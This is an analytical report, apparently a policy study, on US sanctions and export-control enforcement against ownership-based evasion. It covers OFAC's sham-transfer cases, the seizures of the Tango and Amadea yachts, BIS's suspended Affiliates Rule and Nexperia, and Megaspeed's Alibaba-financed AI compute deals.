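The amounts broadly reflect what each party knew and how well it cooperated. OFAC called GVA's violations wilful and the other two cases "non-egregious". IPI cooperated late, while the lawyer answered every subpoena promptly.

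These facts make the cases less alarming for ordinary firms than they first appear. GVA and IPI had met Kerimov and dealt with his nephew, so they knew much more than a share register would show. The lawyer's settlement is more troubling, because someone who repeatedly sought advice and followed it still paid more than $1 million. OFAC acknowledged that the lawyer had relied on advice but did not list that reliance as a mitigating factor. That gives professionals little reason to pay for an opinion unless they also tell whoever writes it everything they know about the client.

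OFAC's reasoning in the lawyer's case also comes close to a control test. OFAC found that the relative's involvement let the oligarch keep control over decisions. It treated that control as evidence that he still had a property interest, but control did not by itself block the trust. The evidence was strong because almost all the trust's money had come from him. None of the three cases settles what would happen if a listed person directed a company without ever funding it or taking anything from it.

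### Criminal charges over the yacht Tango

A criminal case over a yacht tests more directly whether an owner can escape sanctions by reducing his stake below 50 percent. US prosecutors charged Vladislav Osipov, a Russian who ran a family office in Switzerland, and Richard Masters, a British businessman, over the $90 million Tango. The Justice Department's *Arrest and Criminal Charges Announced Against British and Russian Businessmen* identifies the yacht's owner as Viktor Vekselberg, whom OFAC had listed in 2018.

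Osipov and others allegedly restructured the yacht's holding company so that Vekselberg's share fell below half, while he and his family remained the yacht's only users. According to King & Spalding's *Recent OFAC and DOJ Activity Signals Potential New Era* (2025), Osipov asked the court in April 2024 to dismiss the charges, citing OFAC's statement in FAQ 398 that its rule concerns ownership and not control. Prosecutors replied that the rule was neither a "safe harbor" nor the only test. They argued that Osipov's reading would let any listed person avoid sanctions by working through a shell company in which they owned less than half.

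The prosecutors' argument is persuasive for a yacht, because exclusive use is a large part of owning one. It would be weaker for a factory with independent partners, where a 49 percent owner may have given up half the profits. OFAC's published guidance may also help a defendant more in a criminal case than in a civil one, because a conviction requires a wilful violation and someone who honestly relied on FAQ 398 may not have acted wilfully.

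### The Amadea and straw owners

The US government confiscated a larger yacht, the Amadea, without having to prove at trial who owned it. The government alleged that the yacht was Kerimov's and that people acting for him had paid more than $1 million through US banks for its upkeep. Eduard Khudainatov, a former head of the oil company Rosneft, contested the seizure because his company Millemarin held legal title.

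In *United States v. The M/Y Amadea* (2026), the Second Circuit held that Khudainatov was a straw owner with "bare title" to the yacht, so he lost nothing when the government seized it and had no standing to object. The courts examined what he had left after a September 2021 agreement to sell the yacht for €225 million to a Cayman Islands company less than a week old. The buyer took over the yacht's use and running costs after the first payment of €45 million, and paid the rest by the end of October. Khudainatov's family stopped using the yacht, and none of his belongings were on board when the government seized it.

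Nobody else claimed the Amadea, so the government won by default. Under this procedure, a hidden owner must either come forward and explain his interest or lose the asset. The appeals court did not have to decide whether Kerimov was the real owner. Khudainatov has since asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that a titleholder should be able to contest a forfeiture, according to Law360's *Russian Billionaire Takes Yacht Forfeiture Suit To High Court*.

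The same approach is less useful for a company that is still operating. A yacht has a clear set of users and running costs, but a business may have hundreds of employees and real minority shareholders who would contest its seizure.

### The advisory of March 2026

On 31 March 2026 OFAC collected the lessons of these cases in its advisory on sham transactions. It lists seven warning signs.

| Warning sign | What OFAC tells firms to look for |
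|---|---|
| Unreasonable terms | A price that is too low, or other terms that unrelated parties would not accept |
| Family or close associates | A recipient who may be holding the property for the listed person |
| Unclear purpose | No business reason for the transfer, or a recipient with no relevant experience |
| Needless complexity | Layers of companies or trusts, especially in places with weak supervision or little connection to the property |
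| Continued involvement | A listed person who still helps to use, manage or dispose of the property |
| Timing | A transfer shortly before or after the listing |
| Evasive answers | Vague replies, or none, to questions about the listed person's role |

OFAC recommends this review only where a blocked person once had a documented interest. If the review shows that the interest continues, a firm must freeze and report the property if it is in the United States or a US person holds it. Otherwise, the firm should avoid dealing with the property unless OFAC gives permission.

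The advisory describes good evidence that a sale is real, namely that it took place between unrelated parties, at market value, in a competitive market. Davis Polk's complaint that firms cannot tell how to clear a warning sign is therefore slightly unfair. An auction of a listed man's shares would meet that description, and a valuation might settle doubts about the price in a private sale. But the description is little help with gifts and family trusts, which by definition involve related people and no price.

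### Whether the bright line survives

Law firms disagree about how much the advisory changed. Davis Polk argues that it erodes the "bright line" between ownership and control. OFAC had warned about sham transfers of "ownership interests" in FAQ 402, but the advisory refers to "interests" in general. On this reading, a company could be blocked because a listed person can influence it, perhaps even if that person never owned half of it.

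Other firms see more continuity. Chalos & Co's *OFAC Calls Out Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* describes the advisory as building directly on FAQ 402, and Freshfields notes that the 50 percent rule was not a safe harbour. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* calls the rule "a floor, not a ceiling" for the checks a company should make.

The advisory's text suggests that the law has not changed. OFAC states in one footnote that the advisory has no legal force, and in another that it supplements the 50 percent rule with factors for checking whether a sale was real. The 2022 regulations already defined the broad word "interest" to cover interests of any kind.

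Davis Polk's claim about practice is better supported. OFAC's definition of a sham includes setting up "arrangements" that conceal an interest, so it can cover someone who funded a trust and never transferred any shares in a company. The warning sign about helping to manage property is also hard to distinguish from a control test. In the trust cases, OFAC relied on who had supplied the money and who influenced decisions, not on a hidden shareholding of a particular size.

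A firm could once look only at the current share register, but it now also needs to know whether a listed person used to own the company or paid for it. If a listed person has always openly held 40 percent of a company and also runs it, FAQ 398 still applies and the company is not automatically blocked. If he held 80 percent and transferred half of that stake to a cousin who paid nothing, his remaining 40 percent is no longer enough to conclude that the company is not blocked.

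WilmerHale adds that the advisory may help OFAC show that it gave firms fair notice before penalising them. A firm that relied on the percentage alone in 2018 could argue that OFAC's own guidance had misled it, but that argument will be much harder to make about a deal in 2027.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the EU have control tests, so they can reach many of the same arrangements without proving that a transfer was a sham. OFAC has to infer a hidden interest from a sanctioned person's control of the company, or list the company by name.

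Britain's maximum civil penalty for large sums is half the value of the funds, compared with twice the value in the United States. Under the British formula, the maximum for GVA's four dealings would have been about $53.5 million, a quarter of what OFAC imposed. The threat of a fine is therefore a weaker deterrent for a London adviser deciding whether to keep a listed client, although the wider British test covers more clients.

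In the EU, national authorities enforce the sanctions, and they have found it much easier to freeze assets than to confiscate them. According to a Forbes (2026) article republished by the Chinese site Huxiu, 11 Western governments froze or seized at least 20 yachts, worth about $4.3 billion, after the invasion of Ukraine. By August 2026, governments had confiscated only four, and 15 were still in European ports. Upkeep had cost about $390 million, of which Italy had paid nearly $100 million.

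The owner of a frozen asset keeps title to it, and confiscation usually requires proof of a crime. Forbes blames the delay on the EU's incomplete legal procedures and the yachts' complicated ownership. Some European authorities are now using criminal investigations. SuperyachtNews' *Sale of Amadea*, citing Le Monde, describes a French inquiry into Riviera villas worth more than €38 million. Investigators link some of the villas to a businessman's daughter through layers of companies.

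These yacht figures measure how hard it is to confiscate frozen property, not how often owners use sham transfers. They still matter for deterrence, because an owner who expects a freeze but no confiscation may keep his structure in place and wait for the sanctions to end.

### How much the cases have achieved

OFAC's greatest success was blocking the Heritage Trust, which held about $1.3 billion, when it was about to sell everything and move the proceeds abroad. OFAC had learned in April 2021 of a planned transfer of shares, allegedly for a blocked person's benefit, and traced the shares to the trust. It blocked the trust 14 months later, and the money is frozen but has not been confiscated.

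OFAC penalised GVA six and a half years after its first violation and four years after its last. It settled with IPI more than seven years after the first payment. By then the people involved may have changed jobs or closed their funds, so such a late penalty deters little unless it is very large.

The US government sold the yacht Amadea at auction in September 2025 for $187 million, according to ПРАЙМ's *Возможная яхта бизнесмена Керимова ушла с молотка за 187 миллионов долларов* (2026). Hessoun (2026), in *Yachts russes saisis*, puts the cost of maintaining it until then at $36 million and the discount from its pre-war value at 37 percent. Subtracting maintenance leaves about $151 million before legal costs. The Tango, by contrast, is still in a marina in Mallorca after more than four years and has cost American taxpayers about $14 million, Forbes reports. Governments worldwide have confiscated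 only about 5 percent of the $58 billion in oligarchs' assets that they froze.

The penalties in the three OFAC cases total about $229 million, 94 percent of it from the GVA case. All of them were imposed on American advisers and funds. Kerimov lost the use of his frozen assets but paid none of these penalties. In the Tango case, prosecutors charged two men who allegedly helped Vekselberg.

OFAC has good reason to pursue advisers, because it can reach a firm in San Francisco or Chicago far more easily than a billionaire in Moscow, and a listed owner cannot invest in the United States without such firms. If they refuse his money, he loses access to US investments even if nobody can collect a fine from him. The approach works less well against a family office in Dubai or a trust company in an uncooperative country, because those advisers may never use the US financial system.

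OFAC has become harsher with the violators it finds. WilmerHale counts three penalty notices in 2025, compared with one in the previous five years. OFAC also judged nearly 65 percent of its 2025 cases egregious, up from 42 percent in 2024. These figures cover only completed cases, so they don't measure how many violations OFAC misses.

The number of penalties doesn't measure how much evasion exists. Ten cases a year could mean that OFAC catches 10% of 100 sham transfers or 1% of 1,000. An increase in penalties could come from more evasion or better detection. One trust led to all three of the 2025 cases described here, so they were not independent discoveries. The known cases were also the easiest kind to pursue, because the assets were in the United States and American firms had records that OFAC could demand.

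A better estimate would need a second source that finds sham transfers in a different way, such as a leak from a company-formation agent. If a leak revealed 40 sham transfers by listed people and OFAC already knew about four of them, it would have detected 10 percent of those cases. That rate would apply to other sham transfers only if the leaked cases were typical, which is doubtful because a single agent's clients tend to use similar structures. But even a rough figure would be a better measure of hidden evasion than the total of OFAC's fines.

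## What the US Affiliates Rule of 2025 showed about the cost of a wider test

OFAC's sham-transfer cases took years, and each depended on evidence about a particular owner. A government can instead widen the rule to cover more companies without any investigation. BIS tried this on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which applied OFAC's 50 percent threshold to the Entity List. The rule was in force for six weeks before the United States suspended it during trade negotiations with China.

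### Naming companies one at a time

Before the Affiliates Rule, BIS's restrictions on a listed company did not apply to its subsidiary unless BIS had listed the subsidiary too. A listing did cover the company's branches, which are legally part of the company, but usually only within one country. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) gives the example of a company listed in China with a sales office in Malaysia. The listing did not cover the office unless BIS had listed it too or there was information that the goods would go to the Chinese company.

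Naming companies individually gives exporters clear notice, because they can search the government's combined screening list for a customer's name without having to study its shareholders. It is also precise, because a committee of officials from several departments needs "specific and articulable facts" about a company before listing it. A subsidiary that makes hospital beds therefore need not lose its American suppliers just because of its owner.

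Officials can also choose when to list a company and can reverse a mistake without changing the rule for everyone else. According to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025), BIS let a Chinese unit of the American distributor Arrow Electronics resume normal business ten days after Arrow took action, and formally removed the unit from the Entity List in November 2025.

The main complaint about this system is that new subsidiaries escape it. Matt Axelrod, a former head of export enforcement at BIS, called the lack of a 50 percent rule "frustrating" for this reason, according to Kharon (2025), a company that sells screening data. Kharon has also reported that some Chinese technology companies set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed.

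But many unlisted subsidiaries are older than the listing, so they were not created to evade it. Harxon, a Chinese satellite communications company, is one of more than a dozen companies that Beijing BDStar majority-owns. BIS listed BDStar in May 2024 over its role in the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023, but did not list Harxon. According to Sayari's *BIS50* (2025), Harxon has sent Russian buyers more than 60 shipments of goods that Western governments especially want to keep from Russia's military. Sayari sells ownership data and picked the example to promote it, but the case shows that a parent's listing can fail to cover a risky subsidiary for more than a year.

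### What the rule required

Under the Affiliates Rule, a foreign company faced the same restrictions as its listed owners if they held 50 percent or more of it in total. BIS copied OFAC's way of counting indirect stakes level by level. It also added together the stakes of owners on different lists, including the list of military end users and people blocked under certain OFAC programmes.

Unlike a blocked company, a company on the Entity List can face restrictions of varying severity, so BIS needed a rule for customers with more than one listed owner. In its example, company A owns 35 percent of a customer and company B owns 15 percent. A needs a licence for everything covered by US export rules, and BIS normally refuses. B needs one only for goods on the US control list, and BIS decides case by case. The customer is subject to A's stricter terms, and would be even if the two stakes were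 swapped.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* points out that the size of the more restricted owner's stake does not matter. If A owned 1 percent of the customer and B owned 49, the customer would still face A's near-total ban. An exporter that had already found enough listed ownership to reach 50 percent would therefore have to keep checking the small shareholders to learn which terms applied.

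BIS also added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, to its guidance. An exporter that knew a listed company owned part of its customer had to find out how much. If the exporter could not, it needed a licence or an exemption before shipping. BIS treated a significant minority stake, or directors shared with a listed company, as a reason for further checks.

| What the exporter finds | Before the rule | Under the rule |
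|---|---|---|
| A listed company owns 60% of the customer | No licence required because of the owner | Licence on the owner's terms |
| Two listed companies own 35% and 15% | No licence required because of the owners | Licence on the stricter owner's terms |
| A listed company owns an unknown share | No licence required because of the owner | Licence, unless the exporter can establish that the share is too small |
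| A listed company owns 49% | No licence required because of the owner | No automatic requirement, but further checks |
| The customer shares directors with a listed company | No licence required because of the directors | No automatic requirement, but further checks |

The rule's most useful change was its treatment of unknown stakes. If a chain of holding companies ends in a country with poor records, the exporter cannot assume that a listed owner's stake is below the threshold. The customer then has a reason to produce documents that only it can obtain. But the exporter's duty to investigate starts only when it knows of a listed owner. If a nominee holds the shares, the exporter may see no reason to investigate.

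That exporter could still be liable, because BIS can penalise a company that did not know its customer's true owner, although it considers knowledge when setting the penalty. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) note in *New BIS Rule Expands Export Restrictions* that OFAC leaves firms more room for judgement than BIS does, because OFAC does not explicitly require them to investigate apparent minority stakes.

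A subsidiary could ask BIS to exclude it by changing its owner's entry on the list. The committee adds companies by majority vote but changes entries only by unanimous vote, so a single department could keep a subsidiary under restrictions that previously needed a majority to impose. This made mistakes harder to correct, and they were bound to be more common because nobody had examined the subsidiaries individually.

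### How many companies the rule added

The available estimates come from companies that sell ownership data, which gain customers if the number is large.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Kharon | Thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions |
| Sayari | "Tens of thousands" of unlisted companies worldwide |
| WireScreen | More than 20,000 Chinese companies |

WireScreen (2025) says its figure includes companies that have closed or lost their registration. It counts about 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List, so 20,000 more would average about 15 for each. But only about a third of the listed companies have an active subsidiary that meets the threshold. The active companies the rule added therefore belong to a minority of corporate groups, and an exporter could cover much of the risk by learning the structure of those groups.

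A count of companies also measures reach rather than cost, because it gives a dormant subsidiary that never buys American goods, and so adds nothing to the cost, the same weight as an important factory that can add a great deal.

The rule reached businesses whose names would not raise suspicion, such as Latamfiberhome, an Ecuadorian cable company. Sayari found that the Chinese company Fiberhome, which BIS had listed in 2020 over surveillance in Xinjiang, owns 51 percent of it and an Ecuadorian company owns 49 percent. The restrictions would also burden the Ecuadorian partner, but the owners could remove them by transferring two percent of Latamfiberhome's shares from Fiberhome to the partner.

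BIS expected about 250 more licence applications and 35 requests to change a listing each year. It allows 29.4 minutes for each application and 15 hours for each request, or about 650 hours a year for all companies together. This can only be a small part of the time the rule takes, because it leaves out the hours exporters spend checking customers when no licence turns out to be needed. An exporter with 2,000 foreign customers would use 1,000 hours by itself if it spent half an hour on each.

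BIS answered that exporters should already be checking ownership to comply with OFAC's rule. That is reasonable for a bank or large manufacturer that has its customers' shareholder registers on file and only has to compare the same names with a longer list, but not for a small parts supplier that has always relied on a name search. Egan and colleagues think BIS significantly understated the work. They are lawyers who advise exporters, but the 650-hour figure supports their view.

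These checking costs come from the threshold itself, and would have continued every year however carefully BIS had introduced the rule.

### The sudden start

BIS put the rule into effect on the day it released it and invited comments afterwards. BIS said in one version of its press release that the restrictions would generally start 60 days after publication, and in another that they were "immediately effective", with some exceptions for up to 60 days. An exporter that relied on the first version could have broken the law the next day.

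A temporary licence contained the exceptions. It let exporters keep supplying newly covered companies in allied countries, and joint ventures in most of the world if one partner was based in the United States or an allied country. It gave no extra time for shipments to a listed company's wholly owned subsidiary in China. Its end date was unclear because the rule gave both 28 November and 1 December.

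BIS suspended the rule before either date. Exporters who could use the temporary licence never had to operate under the full rule, so the six weeks are poor evidence of what it would cost in a normal year.

Longer notice would have helped exporters prepare, but it would also have given listed companies time to reduce their stakes to 49 percent. The surprise did little to prevent this because the plan was hardly secret. Landon Heid, President Trump's nominee to run export licensing, had told the Senate in April that a 50 percent approach would be a "simple fix". According to Kharon, Bloomberg later reported that the rule was close. A well-advised Chinese group therefore had months to restructure before ordinary exporters had a text to work from. BIS could have published the rule with a later start date and told exporters to treat any stake sold in between as a warning sign.

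### Nexperia and the carmakers

The most visible disruption during the six weeks involved Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025). The Affiliates Rule extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia.

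On 30 September, the day after BIS released the rule, the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 emergency-supply law to restrict what Nexperia's managers could do. Some of its directors went to court the next day. The court suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. On 4 October China restricted exports of parts that Nexperia and its subcontractors made there, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention* (2025).

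The Chinese restrictions affected a plant in Dongguan whose customers included BMW and Volkswagen, according to the Dutch law firm BUREN. The head of Nexperia's Chinese business told Yicai Global (2026) that about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments had come from that plant.

An official Dutch timeline puts the minister's decision in principle to intervene on 25 September, four days before the US rule, so the rule may not have set off the intervention despite their close timing. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) instead justifies the intervention on the grounds that Zhang was improperly moving money, technology and production assets abroad.

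The Affiliates Rule may still have been a cause, because the Dutch had known since June that it was coming. In talks that month, BIS indicated that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to qualify for an exemption, according to Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026), which cites the court record. The prospect of the rule also affected Zhang. In *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* (February 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found indications that he had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". He had also limited the powers of European managers.

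The conflict over Nexperia's ownership began even earlier. Van Gerven (2025) reports in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* that the company's managers asked the Dutch ministry in late 2023 for help in gaining recognition as a Dutch company. The rule probably escalated an existing dispute by giving everyone a deadline.

The carmakers' shortage came more directly from China's export restrictions, and then from a dispute between the Chinese and European parts of Nexperia. The minister had designed his order to let production and exports continue at all of the company's factories. The Dutch court found that the production chain was still severely disrupted and deliveries were in serious jeopardy three months after the Affiliates Rule was suspended in November. If the rule had been the direct cause, its suspension should have restored supplies.

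The shortage therefore resulted mostly from the trade dispute and the fight for control, and is poor evidence against a 50 percent threshold. But it does show that a regulator can't predict a rule's effects from the number of companies it covers, since one company with a critical factory in China gave the Chinese government an effective way to retaliate.

Nexperia also shows that an ownership rule can still cover a company after control of it has changed. The administrator now votes the shares, but the court says they still belong to Wingtech's holding company. If the Affiliates Rule returned, it would still cover Nexperia, even though Wingtech no longer holds a majority of the votes and its founder no longer runs the company. BIS could take this into account only by granting an exemption.

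In November 2026 the court-appointed officials began to gauge investors' interest in a majority or minority stake in Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Only a sale of more than half would take Nexperia out of the rule automatically, because the rule would still cover the company if Wingtech kept exactly 50 percent.

### Suspension in a trade deal

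BIS suspended the rule for one year from 10 November 2025. Sayari's *The BIS Affiliates Rule (50% Rule) Is Suspended* (2026) describes the suspension as part of a trade agreement with China. The Dutch government said China had also promised, under the US–China deal, to let exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories resume. The Dutch government suspended its own order on 19 November, calling China's steps a show of goodwill.

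BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) contains no finding that the rule was too expensive or covered the wrong companies. BIS had asked the public whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent, but it deferred the comments to a later rule. It also scheduled the restrictions to return automatically on 10 November 2026. The suspension is evidence of the rule's value in a negotiation, but it is little evidence of whether the threshold was right.

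An automatic rule is awkward to use in negotiations. When officials name companies individually, they can offer to remove one and keep the rest. In this case, the United States gave up restrictions on every unlisted subsidiary at once, including those it had most reason to worry about. It could have exempted some groups and kept the rule for others, but only with the committee's unanimous agreement.

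Just before the first suspension was due to expire, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. After the two governments held talks in September, China made matching extensions. It suspended export controls on 16 American companies for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and measures against another 11, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). China had imposed both sets of measures in April 2025, months before the Affiliates Rule, so they were not retaliation for it.

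BIS filed the extension on 5 November, less than a week before the restrictions were due to return. Until then, a careful exporter had to be ready to check the ownership of all its foreign customers from 10 November, and it now has to be ready again in January. Using the rule in trade talks creates this uncertainty. The exporter could pay for a checking system once and keep using it if the rule were permanent, or stop preparing if it were repealed.

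BIS has meanwhile gone back to listing companies by name. On 23 November 2026 it listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related firms (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). One of them is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, and BIS cited a risk that advanced computing equipment would reach unauthorised users (IANS, *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit*, 2026).

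The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already requires a licence for subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The November 2026 rule added a requirement for customers in Singapore, except qualifying American-based ones. But if one of the seven firms set up a new subsidiary to buy ordinary servers or networking equipment, the parent's Entity List entry would not automatically cover it unless the Affiliates Rule returned.

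## How companies gain computing power without owning shares

When BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, the company's only registered shareholder was another Singapore company, which BIS had not previously listed. Judging by Megaspeed's share register, the Affiliates Rule would not have covered the company even with a 1 percent threshold. Yet Megaspeed had agreed to supply a huge amount of computing power to an Alibaba subsidiary that owned none of its shares.

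### From owning chips to financing them

Owning chips lets a company run what it likes on them, move them or sell them, whereas owning a data centre operator gives it votes and a claim on profits. Suppose an American pension fund owns 60 percent of a Malaysian operator with 10,000 chips, and a Chinese AI developer rents 9,000 of them. The fund controls the operator but uses none of its computing power. A test of the operator's ownership would miss the developer, because it rents the chips and owns no shares.

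Renting lets the developer use the chips for a fixed period. The developer cannot take them to China, and the operator can cut off its access if the contract or the law allows. The developer gains influence if it pays in advance, especially if the operator needs that money to buy the chips. It can also ask for security, which is a right to claim particular assets if the operator fails to deliver.

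These terms have ordinary commercial reasons. An operator with little capital cannot buy thousands of chips before it has a customer, and a customer that pays early could lose its money if the operator went bankrupt. A Japanese or American customer might want the same protection.

### Megaspeed's owners

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, which Bloomberg described as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming company. In October 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton called 7Road "Chinese government-owned" when he asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed, according to swark.today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025). The Singapore government does not mention state ownership in its account of the case.

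In March 2023 the company took the name Megaspeed International, and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who became managing director that month. In November 2023 Swiftdata, a Singapore company only weeks old, acquired all of Megaspeed's 10 million shares, and Huang's term as managing director ended, as Liang reported in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026). One Singaporean is the sole director of both companies.

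Huang kept her power over the business. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes her as Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" at the time of the police investigation, which began in February 2025. Police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning, and Singapore barred her from returning. No court has tested the police's conclusion, but it is the best public evidence that control of Megaspeed did not match share ownership. Singapore's government also had little reason to exaggerate foreign control of a Singapore company.

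Swiftdata's registered address revealed little about who was behind the company. When Liang visited in November 2026, the occupant was an interior design firm whose co-founder said he had been there for more than four years and did not know Swiftdata. Megaspeed had also registered affiliates in several countries with a 29-year-old who gave a newsagent's shop outside Melbourne as his address, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed's links to rural Australian store raise fresh questions in Nvidia scandal* (2026). A careful supplier might have treated these addresses as warning signs, but many genuine holding companies have no office.

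Megaspeed's accounts show that its assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, while its liabilities grew from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion. Subtracting liabilities from assets leaves about $10 million of shareholders' money at the end of 2023, equal to a third of one percent of the assets a year later. Megaspeed then lost $20 million in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), which would have wiped out the shareholders' money unless Swiftdata added more. Megaspeed therefore used other people's money to buy almost everything it acquired that year, or had not yet paid for it, and those people could not be identified from the share register.

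### Alibaba's deposits

Alibaba set up its Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions in July 2023. Apex paid Megaspeed "and other companies" about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US*, 2026). The amount paid to Megaspeed alone is unknown. The same person said such prepayments are common in the data-centre business.

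Reuters later reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total, as reported in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). (The title gives the figure in Singapore dollars.) The total overstates Megaspeed's actual business because it includes loans, deposits and overlapping transactions.

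The Straits Times lists two entries from March 2025 for refundable deposits from Apex, one of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and one of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both amend an agreement that runs until March 2028.

Each deposit comes to about $3.45 million per unit. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded an order in July 2025 for 249 Blackwell modules at $804 million, plus $136 million for extra components. That is $3.2 million per module without the components and $3.8 million with them. If the machines are similar, Apex was putting down roughly the full price of the hardware it wanted to rent, in effect financing its purchase.

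Two other entries suggest that Speedmatrix bought particular machines for Apex. One is a $1.1 billion agreement to add 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Nvidia rates a 72-chip rack of the GB300, the model Speedmatrix ordered, at 180 petaflops for 16-bit numbers. The added capacity therefore equals exactly 249 racks, which matches the 249 modules in the July order. The other agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules, the same as the number of Nvidia H200 servers in an order Speedmatrix recorded.

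Reuters could not establish which orders the companies fulfilled or who ultimately used all the equipment. But two exact matches would be very unlikely if Speedmatrix was buying for general stock.

At 16 bits, the 44,820 petaflops in the $1.1 billion agreement alone come to about 717 million TPP, or 60 times the limit of 12 million in the November 2026 remote-access rule. Before that rule, data centres in the region could legally provide computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese technology companies, as Garekar notes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026).

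The reported records do not settle the legal question of whether Speedmatrix was renting out its own chips or buying them on Apex's behalf. This matters because the headquarters test has restricted purchases by subsidiaries of Chinese companies since November 2023. Apex would look much more like the real purchaser if it chose the machines, paid for them and had exclusive use of them. But Speedmatrix held title to the equipment, and it is normal business for an operator to buy machines to fill a signed order.

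### The pledge over Speedmatrix

Under an agreement dated 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged specified computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex. Apex could claim them if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026, according to Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business, but the corporate records Cheong and Liang describe indicate a narrower pledge.

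The difference matters if Speedmatrix defaults. A creditor with security over a whole business can often appoint someone to run it, while one with security over equipment can usually only take it or have it sold. Speedmatrix had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit, about $2.2 billion, at the end of 2024, so even a narrower pledge could be very valuable.

As long as Speedmatrix meets its obligations, the pledge gives Apex no right to run the company. Still, an operator that cannot refund a large deposit has a strong reason to do what the customer wants. The customer also depends on the operator, because it has already paid and needs the operator to stay in business. A right to appoint Speedmatrix's directors or to refuse its other customers would be stronger evidence of control, but neither Reuters nor Cheong and Liang report such a right.

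US rules also limit what Apex could do with the pledge. Because Apex has a Chinese parent, taking possession of the chips would require a licence under the headquarters test. BIS would probably refuse one, since Apex has also been on the Entity List since November. Apex might still be able to have the machines sold and collect the money. The pledge is therefore more useful to Apex as protection for its deposit and leverage over Speedmatrix than as a way to acquire chips.

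Culper Research, an American short-seller, drew attention to this connection in May 2026. Cheong and Liang report that Culper suggested Megaspeed had paid for its Nvidia chips with billions of dollars from Alibaba through Apex. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so its claim warrants caution. Megaspeed's internal records have since made the financing claim more plausible, but they do not show any hardware reaching China.

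### Official findings and open allegations

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department reported in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US officials inspected the company in Singapore and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

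Speedmatrix placed the order for 249 Blackwell modules with a server maker, not with Nvidia. The order is dated July 2025, the month after Nvidia's decision. If the sale went through, Nvidia's refusal to sell to a customer did not keep its chips from that customer's subsidiary.

Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country on the way to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether someone had then sent the servers elsewhere. In February 2026 they concluded that there was not enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

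The investigation depended on records in other countries. The Ministry of Home Affairs complains that Supermicro, an American server maker, provided limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to US authorities produced little help. This is the ministry's side of a dispute, but it suggests that even police with legal powers struggled to trace the equipment, which a supplier's compliance officer would have had less chance of doing.

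BIS added seven companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, including Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex. The Federal Register notice cites a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting advanced computing equipment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The notice contains no finding that any of them had diverted chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse.

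| Claim | Source | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The seven companies pose a significant risk of diversion | BIS | Official reason for the listing |
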